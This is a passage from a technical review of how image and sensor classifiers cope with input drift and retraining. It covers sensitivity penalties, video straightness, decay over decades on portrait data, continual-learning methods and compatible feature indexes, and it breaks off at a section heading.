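With the guard tuned for cross-entropy, the network recognised acetaldehyde only 7.3% of the time, a failure that average accuracy doesn't show. Tuning the guard for stability raised this to 37.2%, even though it lowered average accuracy. The ten runs used the same sensors and the same division into batches, so their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the random seed, but not that it would hold for other sensors.

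### Two weaker field results

Landers also tried the penalty on two regression tasks. One predicts carbon monoxide levels in an Italian city from gas sensors and weather readings. Its average squared error was 0.449 with ordinary training and 0.415 with an even penalty. A drift penalty gave 0.432 when he estimated the directions from the deployment inputs themselves, which a developer couldn't do in advance, and 0.445 when he estimated them beforehand. With directions estimated beforehand, volatility was better than with ordinary training in only four of ten runs.

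The other task predicts power consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan from the weather and the calendar. Smoothing with directions estimated beforehand cut the average error by about a third, but two random directions did just as well. With only 13 inputs, two random directions cover a fair share of the space, so this result supports smoothing but doesn't show that the choice of directions matters.

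The choice of directions also affects whether the penalty does harm. In the carbon monoxide task, estimating the directions from all the inputs, including weather, increased the error because the penalty suppressed movement that helps predict the answer. Landers avoided this by estimating the directions from only the sensor readings and removing the one most useful for prediction.

The same quantities can serve as a warning sign of changes in risk without requiring labels. Landers multiplies the squared speed of the average input by the squared slope of the score along that movement. Averaged over three consecutive blocks of data, this product had rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.34 with the next squared change in risk on the two tasks, compared with 0.17 and −0.34 for speed alone. The product's correlations are modest, and the power data had only six blocks per run.

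A common alternative is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. In *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (2026), such a classifier separated cattle-collar recordings made in 2024 from those made in 2025 with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence of a shift, but it doesn't show on its own that the shift does any harm, because the score could be just as high if the recordings had moved only in directions where the posture classifier's output doesn't change.

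### Straighter paths through video

Adversarial training doesn't require forecasting the drift, and some evidence suggests that it makes predictions steadier over the few seconds of a video. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, studied the path that a network's representation takes from frame to frame. The work first appeared at NeurIPS 2022 as *Exploring the perceptual straightness of adversarially robust and biologically-inspired visual representations*, so its networks are several years old.

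If $h_t$ is the representation of frame $t$ and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ is the step from the previous frame, the curvature at that point is the angle between consecutive steps,

$$c_t = \arccos\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|},$$

and the curvature of a video is the average angle. Earlier experiments had suggested that human vision straightens natural videos, which would make the next moment easier to predict by extending the line.

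All the adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than their ordinary versions, and most had straighter paths than the raw pixels. Harrington and colleagues then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on VGGSound, a large collection of video clips. The adversarially trained network had straighter paths, and the probability it gave the correct label varied less over each clip.

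Curvature measures the angle between steps and ignores their length, so a representation can have low curvature without being stable. One that moves from $(0,0)$ to $(3,0)$ to $(6,0)$ has zero curvature, while one that moves from $(0,0)$ to $(0.1,0)$ to $(0.1,0.1)$ turns 90 degrees but hardly moves. The smaller variation in the correct label's probability is more direct evidence of stability, but in the output rather than the representation. Low confidence could also explain part of that smaller variation, because a probability that averages 0.5 can have a standard deviation as high as 0.5, but one that averages 0.05 can't exceed about 0.22. Shankar and colleagues' video tests are consistent with this, since their adversarially trained network lost less accuracy on the worst frame but was no more accurate there.

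Networks built to withstand image corruptions or small sideways shifts of the picture did not straighten videos in this way. Adversarially trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel, didn't either. Their output should change whenever something moves, so a straight path would be no advantage.

*Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) also found straightening in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and in one trained on noisy pictures. A ResNet-50 with a fixed first stage modelled on the visual cortex resisted attacks but did not straighten videos beyond that stage, so resistance to attack is not enough by itself to produce straightening. Training on altered pictures seems to matter, perhaps because it makes the Jacobian change less between neighbouring frames, which would bend the path less. More recently, Niu, Savin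 and Simoncelli, in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, made straightness the training objective instead of relying on it as a side effect.

### Accuracy over decades

A deployed classifier may face years of change in its inputs, far longer than the fraction of a second between video frames. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes Wild-Time, a benchmark for such changes that covers images, hospital records and text. Its image sets include Yearbook, the school portraits on which Holzinger and Colletti tested their networks.

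Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, report the accuracy of frozen networks on three such collections. A network trained on portraits from 1930 to 1969 classified 81.3% of later portraits correctly. A network trained on pictures of vehicles and electronic products from 2009 to 2011 had 56.6% accuracy on pictures from 2012 to 2020. A network trained on satellite pictures of land use from 2002 to 2012 had 68.9% accuracy on pictures from the next five years.

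Schirmer and colleagues also tested methods that adjust a network as unlabelled pictures arrive. Adjusting the encoder lowered accuracy to about 46% on the product pictures, and to about 10% on the satellite pictures when they arrived sorted by class. The same methods had raised average accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 73.5% to between 85% and 89%, so success on corruptions was a poor predictor of success under slow natural change. Keeping the encoder fixed and letting only the final layer follow the classes as they moved was safer. It raised accuracy on the portraits to as much as 86.2%, though it made almost no difference on the product pictures.

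A network's accuracy can fall over time because inputs from some years are harder to classify, even if the network isn't out of date. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) reports that one network's accuracy on Yearbook dropped from about 99% to 77% around 1970, and attributes part of the drop to harder portraits. Holzinger and Colletti's results fit this explanation. Their best network trained on portraits up to 1978 scored 85.9% on held-out portraits from that year and 91.4% on later ones.

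### Do accurate networks age faster?

In *Drift Happens* (July 2026), which also found saliency maps narrowing to the eyes, Holzinger and Colletti trained each of 21 models on all portraits up to a cut-off year. They repeated this for many cut-offs and tested each version on every year. They define decay as average accuracy in the cut-off year minus average accuracy over later years. The most accurate networks decayed the most. Convolutional and residual networks lost 12.3 to 13.9 points, pretrained encoders with a new final layer lost 7.9 to 10.4, and the smallest multilayer perceptron lost 7.1. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the larger losses to the period-specific features that make those networks accurate.

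The averaging method makes the ranking doubtful. Networks with an early training cut-off are tested on more later years than those with a late one, so the average over later years gives extra weight to networks trained on little data. Suppose there are three periods, and networks trained up to the first, second and third score 60%, 80% and 90% in every period, so none loses accuracy over time. The average accuracy in the cut-off period is 76.7%. The average over later periods counts the first network twice and the second once, which gives 66.7%. The result would be ten points of apparent decay, and the figure would be larger for any architecture that gains more from extra data.

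Comparing models with the same cut-off avoids this problem. The table uses 1944.

| Model | Decay over all cut-offs | Accuracy in 1944 | Accuracy on later years | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium convolutional network | 13.9 | 98.8% | 81.4% | 17.4 |
| large residual network | 13.9 | 98.4% | 82.9% | 15.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S, pretrained | 9.2 | 96.3% | 78.5% | 17.8 |
| DINOv3-S, pretrained | 7.9 | 82.7% | 62.4% | 20.3 |
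| small multilayer perceptron | 7.1 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 |

With this cut-off, the pretrained encoders lost more accuracy on average than the convolutional networks, 21.4 points against 16.7. DINOv3-S, the steadiest pretrained encoder in the overall ranking, lost more than either network trained from scratch on portraits. The small perceptron still lost least, but its accuracy was low to begin with and was the lowest of all the models on later years. The five most accurate models in 1944 were also the five most accurate on later years.

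The text experiments give a similar reason to look at accuracy on later data, not only at how much error increases. When predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, the pretrained model DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest increase in error, 0.043, but its error on later reviews was 0.849. A small transformer's error rose by 0.090 but was still lower on later reviews, at 0.776.

None of this tests smoothness directly. The architectures differ in size and in what they can learn, and Holzinger and Colletti did not measure how sensitive each network was to the input changes that occurred. A fair test would train the same architecture with and without a sensitivity penalty, on data up to the same year.

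### When steady predictions are wrong

Landers's bound limits how much the risk varies, not how high it is, so it doesn't rule out a classifier that gives every picture the same scores. The even penalty in the gas-sensor study moved the classifier somewhat in this direction, reducing volatility to about a thirtieth of that under ordinary training and lowering accuracy by seven points.

Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, worked out how much weight a training loss can give to steadiness before it rewards wrong answers. For a video of $\tau$ frames with correct outputs $y_t$ and predictions $\hat y_t$, their loss is

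$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\|\hat y_t-y_t\| + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\|\hat y_t-\hat y_{t+1}\|.$$

If $\lambda$ is below ½, the correct outputs always have the lowest loss. By the triangle inequality, if two neighbouring predictions are closer together than the correct outputs, their errors add up to at least the reduction in the gap. Each error can shrink at most two gaps, the one before it and the one after, so the smaller gaps lower the loss by at most $2\lambda$ times the size of the error, which is less than the error adds.

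If $\lambda$ is above $\tau - 1$ and the first prediction is fixed at the correct value, repeating that prediction for the whole video gives the lowest loss. Suppose a deer is present in the first of three frames and then leaves, so the correct outputs are 1, 0, 0. Predicting these gives a loss of $\lambda$ for the one change, while predicting 1, 1, 1 gives a loss of 2 for the two errors. With $\lambda = 3$, the loss is lowest when the classifier keeps reporting the deer after it has left. When $\lambda$ is between the two limits, the predictions with the lowest loss depend on the video.

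Dutson and colleagues keep the original network frozen and add small modules that blend each new feature or output $z_t$ with the previous blended value:

$$\tilde z_t = \beta z_t + (1-\beta)\,\tilde z_{t-1}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight given to the new frame. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.2, about a third of the old value remains five frames after the deer has gone, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The better modules set $\beta$ by comparing the current and previous frames, so they can smooth away sensor noise and still respond when the scene changes. On an image-enhancement task, the best version reduced variation between frames by up to about 35% and improved on the original network's picture quality.

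A sensitivity penalty can't make that distinction over time, because a frozen classifier that sees one picture at a time has no record of the previous frame. The penalty makes the classifier respond less to a given change in the picture, whether a passing cloud or a different animal caused it. If the ecologists test only on clips in which the same deer stays in view, this loss of response will look like an improvement. They also need to test on clips in which one animal leaves and another arrives, and count how many frames the classifier takes to change its answer.

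## Keeping representations stable when the classifier is retrained

When the ecologists retrain the network on a new year's labels, its representations of old pictures can drift. Whether this is harmful depends on what else relies on those representations.

### Who needs stable features

Search systems often store feature vectors. Suppose the ecologists keep an index of vectors for ten million past pictures and find similar animals by comparing a new picture's vector with the index. After retraining, new vectors may no longer be comparable with the stored ones. The ecologists could run every old picture through the new encoder, which would take under three hours at 1,000 pictures a second and is usually the simplest solution for a project of this size. But *Stationary Representations* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2024) points out that re-encoding a very large collection after every update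 may take too much computation, and that it is impossible if the original pictures are no longer accessible for privacy reasons.

A final layer that nobody retrains has the same problem. If three parks share one encoder and each has fitted its own final layer, an update to the encoder can break all three classifiers.

A network that learns tasks one after another has a looser requirement. It needs to stay accurate on the earlier tasks, but its features may not have to stay the same if its final layer can change along with the encoder.

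### Measuring drift

Representational drift is easy to measure as long as the ecologists prepare before they retrain.

1. Set aside a few hundred labelled pictures as a probe set. Never train on them, and never change the set.
2. Save a checkpoint of the network after every retraining.
3. Run the probe set through each checkpoint with identical cropping and scaling. Record the predicted classes and the representations at the layer that other systems use.
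4. Compare the checkpoints in pairs.

Batch normalisation complicates the third step. It rescales features using running averages from training, which depend on the order of the training data, so features can move for reasons other than a change in the weights. Si and Qin avoided this by using a normalisation that depends only on the picture. Ecologists whose classifier uses batch normalisation should leave it in, because any movement of the features degrades a stored index, whatever the cause.

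Let $r_i(x)$ be the representation of picture $x$ at checkpoint $i$, and let $P$ be the number of probe pictures. The average cosine similarity between checkpoints $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_x \frac{r_i(x)\cdot r_j(x)}{\|r_i(x)\|\,\|r_j(x)\|}.$$

It is 1 if every vector keeps its direction. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the relations between pictures. For each checkpoint, make a table $G_i$ of the similarity between every pair of probe pictures, then shift its entries so that every row and column averages zero, which gives $\tilde G_i$. With $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries,

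$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j) = \frac{\langle \tilde G_i, \tilde G_j\rangle}{\|\tilde G_i\|_F\,\|\tilde G_j\|_F}.$$

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose retraining rotates two-dimensional features through 90 degrees.

| Picture | Old features | New features | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| deer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| fox | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| badger | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

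Every vector is now at right angles to its old position, so the average cosine similarity between old and new vectors is 0. But the similarity between the deer and the fox is still 0.6, between the fox and the badger 0.8, and between the deer and the badger 0. The table of similarities hasn't changed, so CKA is 1.

The share of changed predictions also depends on which final layer is used. Suppose the old final layer's class vectors equal the old features in the table. If the ecologists keep that layer and use it with the new encoder, it labels all three animals as badgers, so two of the three predictions change. If retraining rotates the class vectors along with the features, no prediction changes. The share is therefore worth computing twice, once with each checkpoint's own final layer and once with the old final layer on the new encoder.

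A high cosine similarity can also be misleading. Many networks produce features that are never negative, so all their representations share a large component. Suppose the deer, fox and badger have features $(10, 2)$, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, 0)$, and retraining swaps those of the deer and the fox. The average cosine similarity between old and new features is 0.997, although a final layer that separates the species by the second number would now label deer as foxes and foxes as deer. CKA is only about a quarter. A useful baseline is the average cosine similarity between different animals at the old checkpoint. Here it is 0.990, so 0.997 is weak evidence of stability.

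Cosine similarity and the share of predictions that change under the old final layer suit systems that depend on the old coordinates, such as an index or a final layer that nobody updates. The most direct way to test an index is to search it with new vectors and measure how often the results are right. CKA is suited to checking whether the encoder still arranges the pictures in the same way, so that a new final layer could separate them as before. For people who see only the labels, accuracy and the share of predictions that change with the new final layer matter most.

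When CKA is close to 1, the ecologists can also try a repair that takes little computation. They fit the rotation that best maps the probe set's new vectors onto the old ones, then apply it to each new vector before searching the index. In the example, turning the new vectors back by 90 degrees restores every search. Biondi and colleagues criticise methods that convert the stored vectors instead, because these still have to process the whole index, and the chain of conversions grows with every update. A rotation can't undo changes in the relations between pictures, so the repair's success depends on how much of the drift is rotation.

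### What each training method holds in place

Five common methods differ in what they keep close to its old state. The rotation example shows the difference when the class vectors rotate with the features, which leaves every score unchanged.

| Method | What it holds in place | Does training resist the joint rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor penalty | the features of chosen old pictures | yes |
| Weight penalty | the weights, often with more force on important ones | yes, if the rotation changes weights that count as important |
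| Distillation | the old network's outputs | no |
| Replay | correct answers on stored old pictures | no |
| Fixed final layer | the class vectors | yes, because the class vectors can't rotate |

Si and Qin's anchor penalty is the squared distance between a picture's new and old features, divided by the average squared length of the old features. A 90-degree rotation moves a vector of length $\|r\|$ by a squared distance of $2\|r\|^2$, so the penalty is 2 times the penalty strength, even though the rotation changes no scores.

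Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known weight penalty, adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\theta_k^*)^2$$

to the loss for each earlier task. Here $\theta_k^*$ is the value of weight $k$ at the end of that task, and $F_k$ estimates how much the task depends on it. Moving a weight with importance 10 by 0.1 costs as much as moving one with importance 0.1 by a full unit. Features can therefore still drift through changes to weights that the old tasks hardly use.

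Limiting the movement of all the weights does limit the change in the features. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, prove this for a network of $\ell$ layers in which no layer's weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor $S$, and the nonlinear functions between layers never increase distances:

$$\|C-\tilde C\|_F \le \frac{4\|Z\|_F}{m}\,\sqrt{\ell}\;S^{\ell-1}\,\|\Theta-\tilde\Theta\|.$$

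$Z$ contains the input images, $\Theta$ and $\tilde\Theta$ are the two sets of weights, and $m$ is the smaller overall size of the two networks' features. $C$ and $\tilde C$ are rescaled matrices of dot products between images, so the bound concerns relations like those that CKA compares, not individual vectors. With ten layers and $S=2$, the factor $S^{\ell-1}$ is 512, which makes the bound very loose. The bound is tighter when layers stretch their inputs less, but this may also shrink $m$.

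Distillation keeps a copy of the old network and trains the new one to assign similar probabilities to the old classes. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) compares the two networks' outputs on the new task's images, so it doesn't require storing old ones. If the new images look very different from the old ones, agreement on the new images may not ensure agreement on the old ones.

Replay mixes stored old pictures into the new training data. When the encoder's features for the old classes change, training on these pictures lets the final layer adjust to them. This keeps the encoder and final layer consistent with each other, but not with an index of vectors computed before retraining.

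Fixing the final layer discourages feature changes that alter the scores, but not changes in directions that have no effect on them. With five classes and 512 features, the decision depends on at most four directions in the feature space. Features can drift in the remaining 508 without affecting any decision, but this drift would affect a search that uses all 512 numbers.

### Fixed class vectors for search

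Biondi and colleagues use a fixed final layer with 1,024 class vectors, all equally far apart, that span a 1,023-dimensional space. Training never changes these vectors. Most are unassigned at the start and reserved for later classes. The loss counts the unassigned vectors as wrong answers, which keeps the representations of known-class images away from them.

They aim for compatibility, which an earlier paper had defined for every pair of pictures $x$ and $x'$. If both show the same class, then

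$$d\big(h_{\text{old}}(x),\,h_{\text{new}}(x')\big) \le d\big(h_{\text{old}}(x),\,h_{\text{old}}(x')\big),$$

and if they show different classes, the inequality is reversed. In other words, replacing the old encoder with the new one should bring a picture closer to stored pictures of its own class and take it further from the rest.

Even a good update can't generally meet both conditions. Suppose the features of each class scatter around a fixed class vector at a mean squared distance of 0.5, and the squared distance between two class vectors is 2. If the scatter is independent from picture to picture, the mean squared distance between two old pictures is $0.5+0.5=1$ within a class and $2+0.5+0.5=3$ between classes. Retraining then reduces the mean squared distance of new features from their class vector to 0.2. Between a stored picture and a new one, the distances become 0.7 and 2.7, so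 the same-class condition holds but the different-class condition fails. This doesn't harm the search, because the gap between the two distances is still 2. Biondi and colleagues prove that fixed class vectors come as close as possible to meeting both conditions on average, assuming that updates tighten the scatter and that the encoder is flexible enough to place each picture's features independently.

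They fine-tuned a network on seven tasks in turn, replacing it before the third and fifth tasks with one pretrained on more classes. Their method adds a loss that matches each picture's new and old features. They compared it with backward-compatible training, which uses the old final layer to guide the new encoder, and measured search accuracy on ten classes left out of the fine-tuning.

| Encoder for the index | Encoder for the query | Backward-compatible training | Fixed class vectors |
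|---|---|---|---|
| after task 1 | after task 1 | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| after task 1 | after task 2 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| after task 1 | after task 7 | 9.4% | 61.8% |
| after task 7 | after task 7 | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Backward-compatible training worked when the encoder was only fine-tuned, but after the encoder replacements it did no better than guessing. With fixed class vectors, the last encoder searched the oldest index better than the original encoder had, though re-encoding the index would still have added 15 points. The fixed vectors also lowered accuracy at the start by more than five points.

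The replacement networks in this method were trained with the same fixed class vectors, so the ecologists couldn't download BioCLIP 2 and expect it to work with an index from another encoder. Everyone who trains an encoder for the shared index has to agree on the class vectors in advance.

### Learning twenty tasks in sequence

The most direct evidence on the drawbacks of stability comes from Si and Qin's August 2026 study. For each method, they trained ten ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 100 ImageNet categories, divided into 20 tasks of five. After every task, they ran held-out pictures from the first task through the network. They specified which task each picture came from, so the network only had to choose among five categories.

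With ordinary training, the networks learned each new task but quickly forgot earlier ones. EWC with a very strong penalty kept representations almost unchanged, but the networks learned later tasks poorly. LwF retained old tasks better than ordinary training but worse than replay, and its features drifted gradually. Replay, with 300 stored pictures per category, retained old tasks best overall, and its networks kept learning throughout the sequence. However, their representations of the first task's pictures drifted further with every new task.

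Much of this drift preserved the relations between pictures. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between consecutive checkpoints and about 0.68 to 0.80 between the first and last. The correlation between a picture's old and new features fell much more, so an index of old vectors would have worked less well even though the network's accuracy on the first task stayed high.

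The earliest stage was an exception, with a CKA of only about 0.64 between neighbouring checkpoints and large differences between networks. These figures describe the full activation maps at each stage, not the pooled vector passed to the final layer, so they don't directly predict how well a search would work.

A second experiment used recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of decision-making and memory. With replay, accuracy was at least 95% for almost every task at every checkpoint. But the correlation between a trial's full pattern of activity at the first and last checkpoints was only 0.59. The correlation was about 0.63 for each unit's average activity over a trial and about 0.43 for the timing of each unit's activity. Networks trained with EWC or LwF didn't learn the sequence reliably enough to compare their drift with that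 of networks trained with replay.

These comparisons can't show whether preventing drift hinders learning, because the methods differ in many other ways. Si and Qin therefore kept replay and added an anchor penalty on the first task's features in the last two stages. A stronger anchor reduced drift in those features but also lowered the network's accuracy on new tasks. Accuracy on the first task hardly changed, because replay was already protecting it. An ecologist who needs only correct labels would therefore have no reason to use the anchor, though someone with an index to preserve might.

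This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers varied the anchor directly. It doesn't show that drift itself helps learning, since the penalty may also block useful changes that have little to do with drift. The penalty is also strict, because it applies even to rotations that preserve the relations between pictures and to movement in directions that don't affect any decision. Si and Qin don't rule out an anchor that interferes less with learning, and a penalty on changes in the table of similarities might be one. They also appear to have measured drift on the same pictures they used in the penalty, so other pictures from the first task may have moved more than the measured ones. All the networks learned the tasks in the same order.

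### Stable behaviour with drifting features

The results under replay fit an argument that van der Veldt and colleagues had made from neuroscience. In mice, the responses of individual brain cells to a familiar place gradually change over weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. The information in a large population of cells is much steadier than the activity of any one cell. They propose that the changes come partly from constant turnover of connections and partly from learning, and that further adjustments maintain the old behaviour.

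Training can preserve an artificial network's behaviour on old tasks by restricting new learning to changes that don't affect those tasks' outputs, or by letting the features move and correcting the later layers, as replay does. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which hidden features changed under both approaches while performance on old tasks stayed stable. They expected weight penalties and frozen components to suppress drift, and replay and distillation to permit it. Si and Qin's results on images match this expectation.

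Van der Veldt and colleagues regard drift as a by-product of balancing old and new learning, with no obvious benefit for retaining old tasks. They also consider whether it might counteract loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn during long training. Remedies include resetting some weights or adding noise, and both would probably change old features. They expect that combining such a remedy with replay would make representations drift while performance stays stable, but this is a hypothesis.

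The comparison with brains has limits. In one theoretical study of artificial networks, learning extra tasks sped up the drift of earlier ones, but in mice, exposure to new environments slowed it. Some brain representations, such as those of bats flying fixed routes, hardly drift. A brain also has no external index of its old activity. The argument does little to help the parks with their own final layers, because nothing adjusts those layers when the encoder changes.

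### A limit that adapts during training

Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, claim that a network can stay close to its old weights without learning new tasks less well. Their method sets a budget for how far the weights may move from their values at the end of the previous task. A penalty on this movement grows stronger when the weights exceed the budget and weaker when they return within it. They vary the penalty because accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply just after a new task begins, so a strong penalty may be needed only briefly.

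The budget protects old predictions much as a small Lipschitz constant protects them against changes to an image. If no class score changes by more than $C$ per unit of weight movement, moving the weights by $\rho$ shrinks the correct class's lead by at most $2C\rho$, because the correct class's score can fall by up to $C\rho$ and a rival's can rise by up to $C\rho$.

Li and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks with two ImageNet-R categories each. They froze a pretrained vision transformer and trained only a small set of added weights. The classifier compared each picture with an average feature vector for every category seen so far. Final accuracy was 0.66% with the standard optimizer Adam and 73.12% with the adaptive limit, not far below the 79.85% from training on all the categories together. EWC and a constant-strength penalty, even after tuning the penalty, both did worse than the adaptive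 limit.

The claim about new learning is less secure. If forgetting means the fall from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, then average best accuracy is roughly average final accuracy plus average forgetting. In a variant that trained added input vectors instead of added weights, final accuracy was 68.01% with Adam and 72.99% with the limit, while forgetting was 16.15 points with Adam and 7.64 with the limit. The average best accuracy was therefore about 84% with Adam and 81% with the limit. Part of that difference may not reflect worse learning, because a network that is forgetting old categories is less likely to confuse new pictures with them. The limit may still have reduced new learning by about three points, but it reduced forgetting by more.

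This result may differ from Si and Qin's because the networks had different starting points. A pretrained transformer already has features that separate many new categories, so its weights need to move little to learn a task. A ResNet-18 that starts from random weights and has seen five categories still has to develop most of its features. If the ecologists adapt a model like BioCLIP 2, their case is closer to the pretrained transformer's, so it is worth trying a limit on weight movement and reporting accuracy on the newest species separately.

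### Drift within one training run

Features also move while a network trains on a single task, and the later layers can tolerate a good deal of that movement. Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, joined the early layers of a network from one epoch, or pass through the training data, to its later layers from another. Their main consistency score is

$$\Pr\big[g_{t_2}(e_{t_1}(x)) = g_{t_2}(e_{t_2}(x))\big],$$

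where $e_t$ stands for the early layers at epoch $t$ and $g_t$ for the later ones. One minus this score is the share of predictions that change when the later layers receive the older features.

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, later layers from epoch 300 classified over 98% of training pictures correctly when combined with early layers from any epoch between 150 and 300. They also worked with early layers from later epochs, up to 500. Layers further apart in training were less compatible. With later layers from epoch 1000, accuracy fell steadily as the early layers were taken from earlier epochs, back towards 300. Layers from nearby epochs also worked together on test pictures and heavily blurred ones.

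Ruan and colleagues suggest that the moving features act like data augmentation, because the later layers train on many slightly different versions of each picture's features. As evidence, they report that consistency collapsed when they randomised 40% of the training labels. But a network that has to memorise random labels probably has decision boundaries very close to many pictures, so the same movement of features would change more predictions. The weights also moved by only about 7% of their overall size between epochs 150 and 300, which makes the agreement less surprising. For a park with an old final layer, the result is mildly encouraging for small updates on the same data, but it doesn't cover training on new species.

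The path that a representation takes during training may help to predict how much it will drift later. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, summarises the representation at each epoch by the covariance matrix $\rho$ of its features, rescaled to remove their overall size. Tortuosity is the total distance travelled divided by the distance from start to finish:

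$$\tau = \frac{\sum_k d(\rho_k,\rho_{k+1})}{d(\rho_0,\rho_K)}.$$

A representation that moves straight to its final state has a tortuosity of 1, and one that travels twice as far as necessary has a tortuosity of 2.

Small networks learned to classify artificial data for 180 epochs, then trained for 30 more, with 30 random seeds for each of four tasks. Among networks with the same task, those with a tortuosity one standard deviation higher drifted 0.87 standard deviations more over the extra epochs. They were also more sensitive to small random changes in their weights. The distance between the initial and final representations didn't predict drift or sensitivity.

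This measure of drift would miss some changes that matter to an index. The covariance matrix describes the cloud of features as a whole, so it would stay the same if a deer and a fox swapped representations. The link could also arise simply because a network whose features are still moving back and forth at epoch 180 has a long path behind it and will probably keep moving for the next 30 epochs. Comparing tortuosity with the movement over the last few epochs would show whether the earlier path adds any information.

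Krishnagopal also developed an optimizer that accounts for how far each update moves the representation. In tests on very small networks, it produced 29% lower tortuosity than Adam at about the same accuracy. To test whether a more direct path causes less drift later, one could train matched networks with the two optimizers, then continue training both with the same one.

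## Training for smoothness and stability together

When the ecologists retrain a classifier, they may want to make it smoother without moving its representations. These aims could conflict, because smoothing has to change the encoder and an anchor penalty discourages change.

### A model with one direction

The simplest case, meant only as an illustration, is an encoder with a single feature $wx_1$, where $x_1$ is background brightness. The version in use has $w=1$. Retraining minimises

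$$s\,w^2 + m\,(w-1)^2,$$

where $s$ is the weight on smoothness and $m$ is the weight on the anchor. The $s$ term is a Jacobian penalty, and the $m$ term is the mean squared movement of the feature if the pictures have a mean squared brightness of 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{m}{m+s}, \qquad 1-w = \frac{s}{m+s}.$$

The new sensitivity is $w$ and the drift is $1-w$. They always sum to 1, so retraining adds exactly as much drift as it removes sensitivity.

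With $s=m=1$, sensitivity and drift are both 0.5. If the ecologists anchor each retraining to the latest version, the drift between versions is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and sensitivity falls in the same way. The encoder becomes smooth and barely changes from one version to the next. But after three rounds it has drifted 0.875 from the original, so an index built with the original encoder would be badly out of date. If they always anchor to the original instead, sensitivity and drift both stay at 0.5 however often they retrain.

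The sum is 1 only because the old version had a sensitivity of 1. If the ecologists had smoothed the encoder to 0.2 before building the index, the same retraining would give a sensitivity of 0.1 and a drift of 0.1. If they plan to smooth the encoder, it is better to do it before anything depends on the features.

The model leaves out the classification task, so after enough rounds the encoder's output no longer depends on the picture. If good classification requires $w=1$, we can add another $(w-1)^2$ to the loss. With all three weights equal to 1 and the anchor on the latest version, the sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.67, 0.56 and 0.52, and levels off at 0.5. The drift per round falls faster than before, from 0.33 to 0.11 and then 0.04.

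The model also omits new data, random variation between training runs, curvature, and all but one direction. Several of these omissions make the conflict look more certain than it is.

### Why a deep network might avoid the conflict

Training can smooth an encoder in some directions and anchor it in others. If the seasons change brightness while the species differ in fur colour, the ecologists can penalise sensitivity to brightness alone. With the toy encoder $(3x_1, x_2)$, retraining could shrink the coefficient 3 on $x_1$ and leave the redness feature unchanged.

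A nonlinear encoder can also become smoother near each picture without moving that picture's features. Suppose two old pictures are 10 apart and their features are 5 apart. If the features stay fixed, the average slope along the line between the pictures must be at least 0.5. But the encoder can be flat within a distance of 1 of each picture and have a slope of 0.625 over the remaining 8. This causes no drift, although the steeper slope further out could matter for a shift as large as dusk. The encoder can only be flat around each picture if pictures with different features are far enough apart.

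Features can drift without changing the encoder's smoothness. Rotating them, for example, leaves the Jacobian's norm unchanged, so a sensitivity penalty doesn't prevent rotation. An anchor can prevent it without making the encoder less smooth.

Smoothness training might even reduce drift, because it leaves fewer equally good solutions. Suppose again that an animal's shape and its background have equal values in every training picture. A score with weights $(1,0)$ fits as well as one with $(0,1)$, so two training runs could end at different solutions. A small penalty on the squared size of the weights makes $(0.5,0.5)$ the only best solution, so every run ends there. The score is then stable across retraining, but half of it comes from the background, which may not predict the animal at a new site.

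### Networks trained from different starting points

Older experiments support the idea that smoothness training makes separate runs more alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared pairs of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. It found that adversarial training made the two networks in a pair share more invariances, which are changes to a picture that leave the representation unaffected. The same happened when the two networks had trained on different datasets. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that adversarial training also increased the similarity between layers of networks that had learned by different methods.

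This is encouraging for anyone who retrains from scratch, but it doesn't show that an old index would still work. Rotating a network's features leaves its invariances unchanged, so two networks can have the same invariances and still produce vectors that can't be compared. These experiments also didn't test one network through successive updates.

The choice of activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, also affects reproducibility. An activation function is smooth if its slope has no jumps, which is different from low sensitivity. *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020) found that retrained networks differed less in their predictions with smooth activations than with ReLU, at the same or better accuracy. In a controlled comparison, *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) found the smallest differences with no nonlinearity, larger ones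 with smooth activations and the largest with ReLU.

### Smoother features, looser classes

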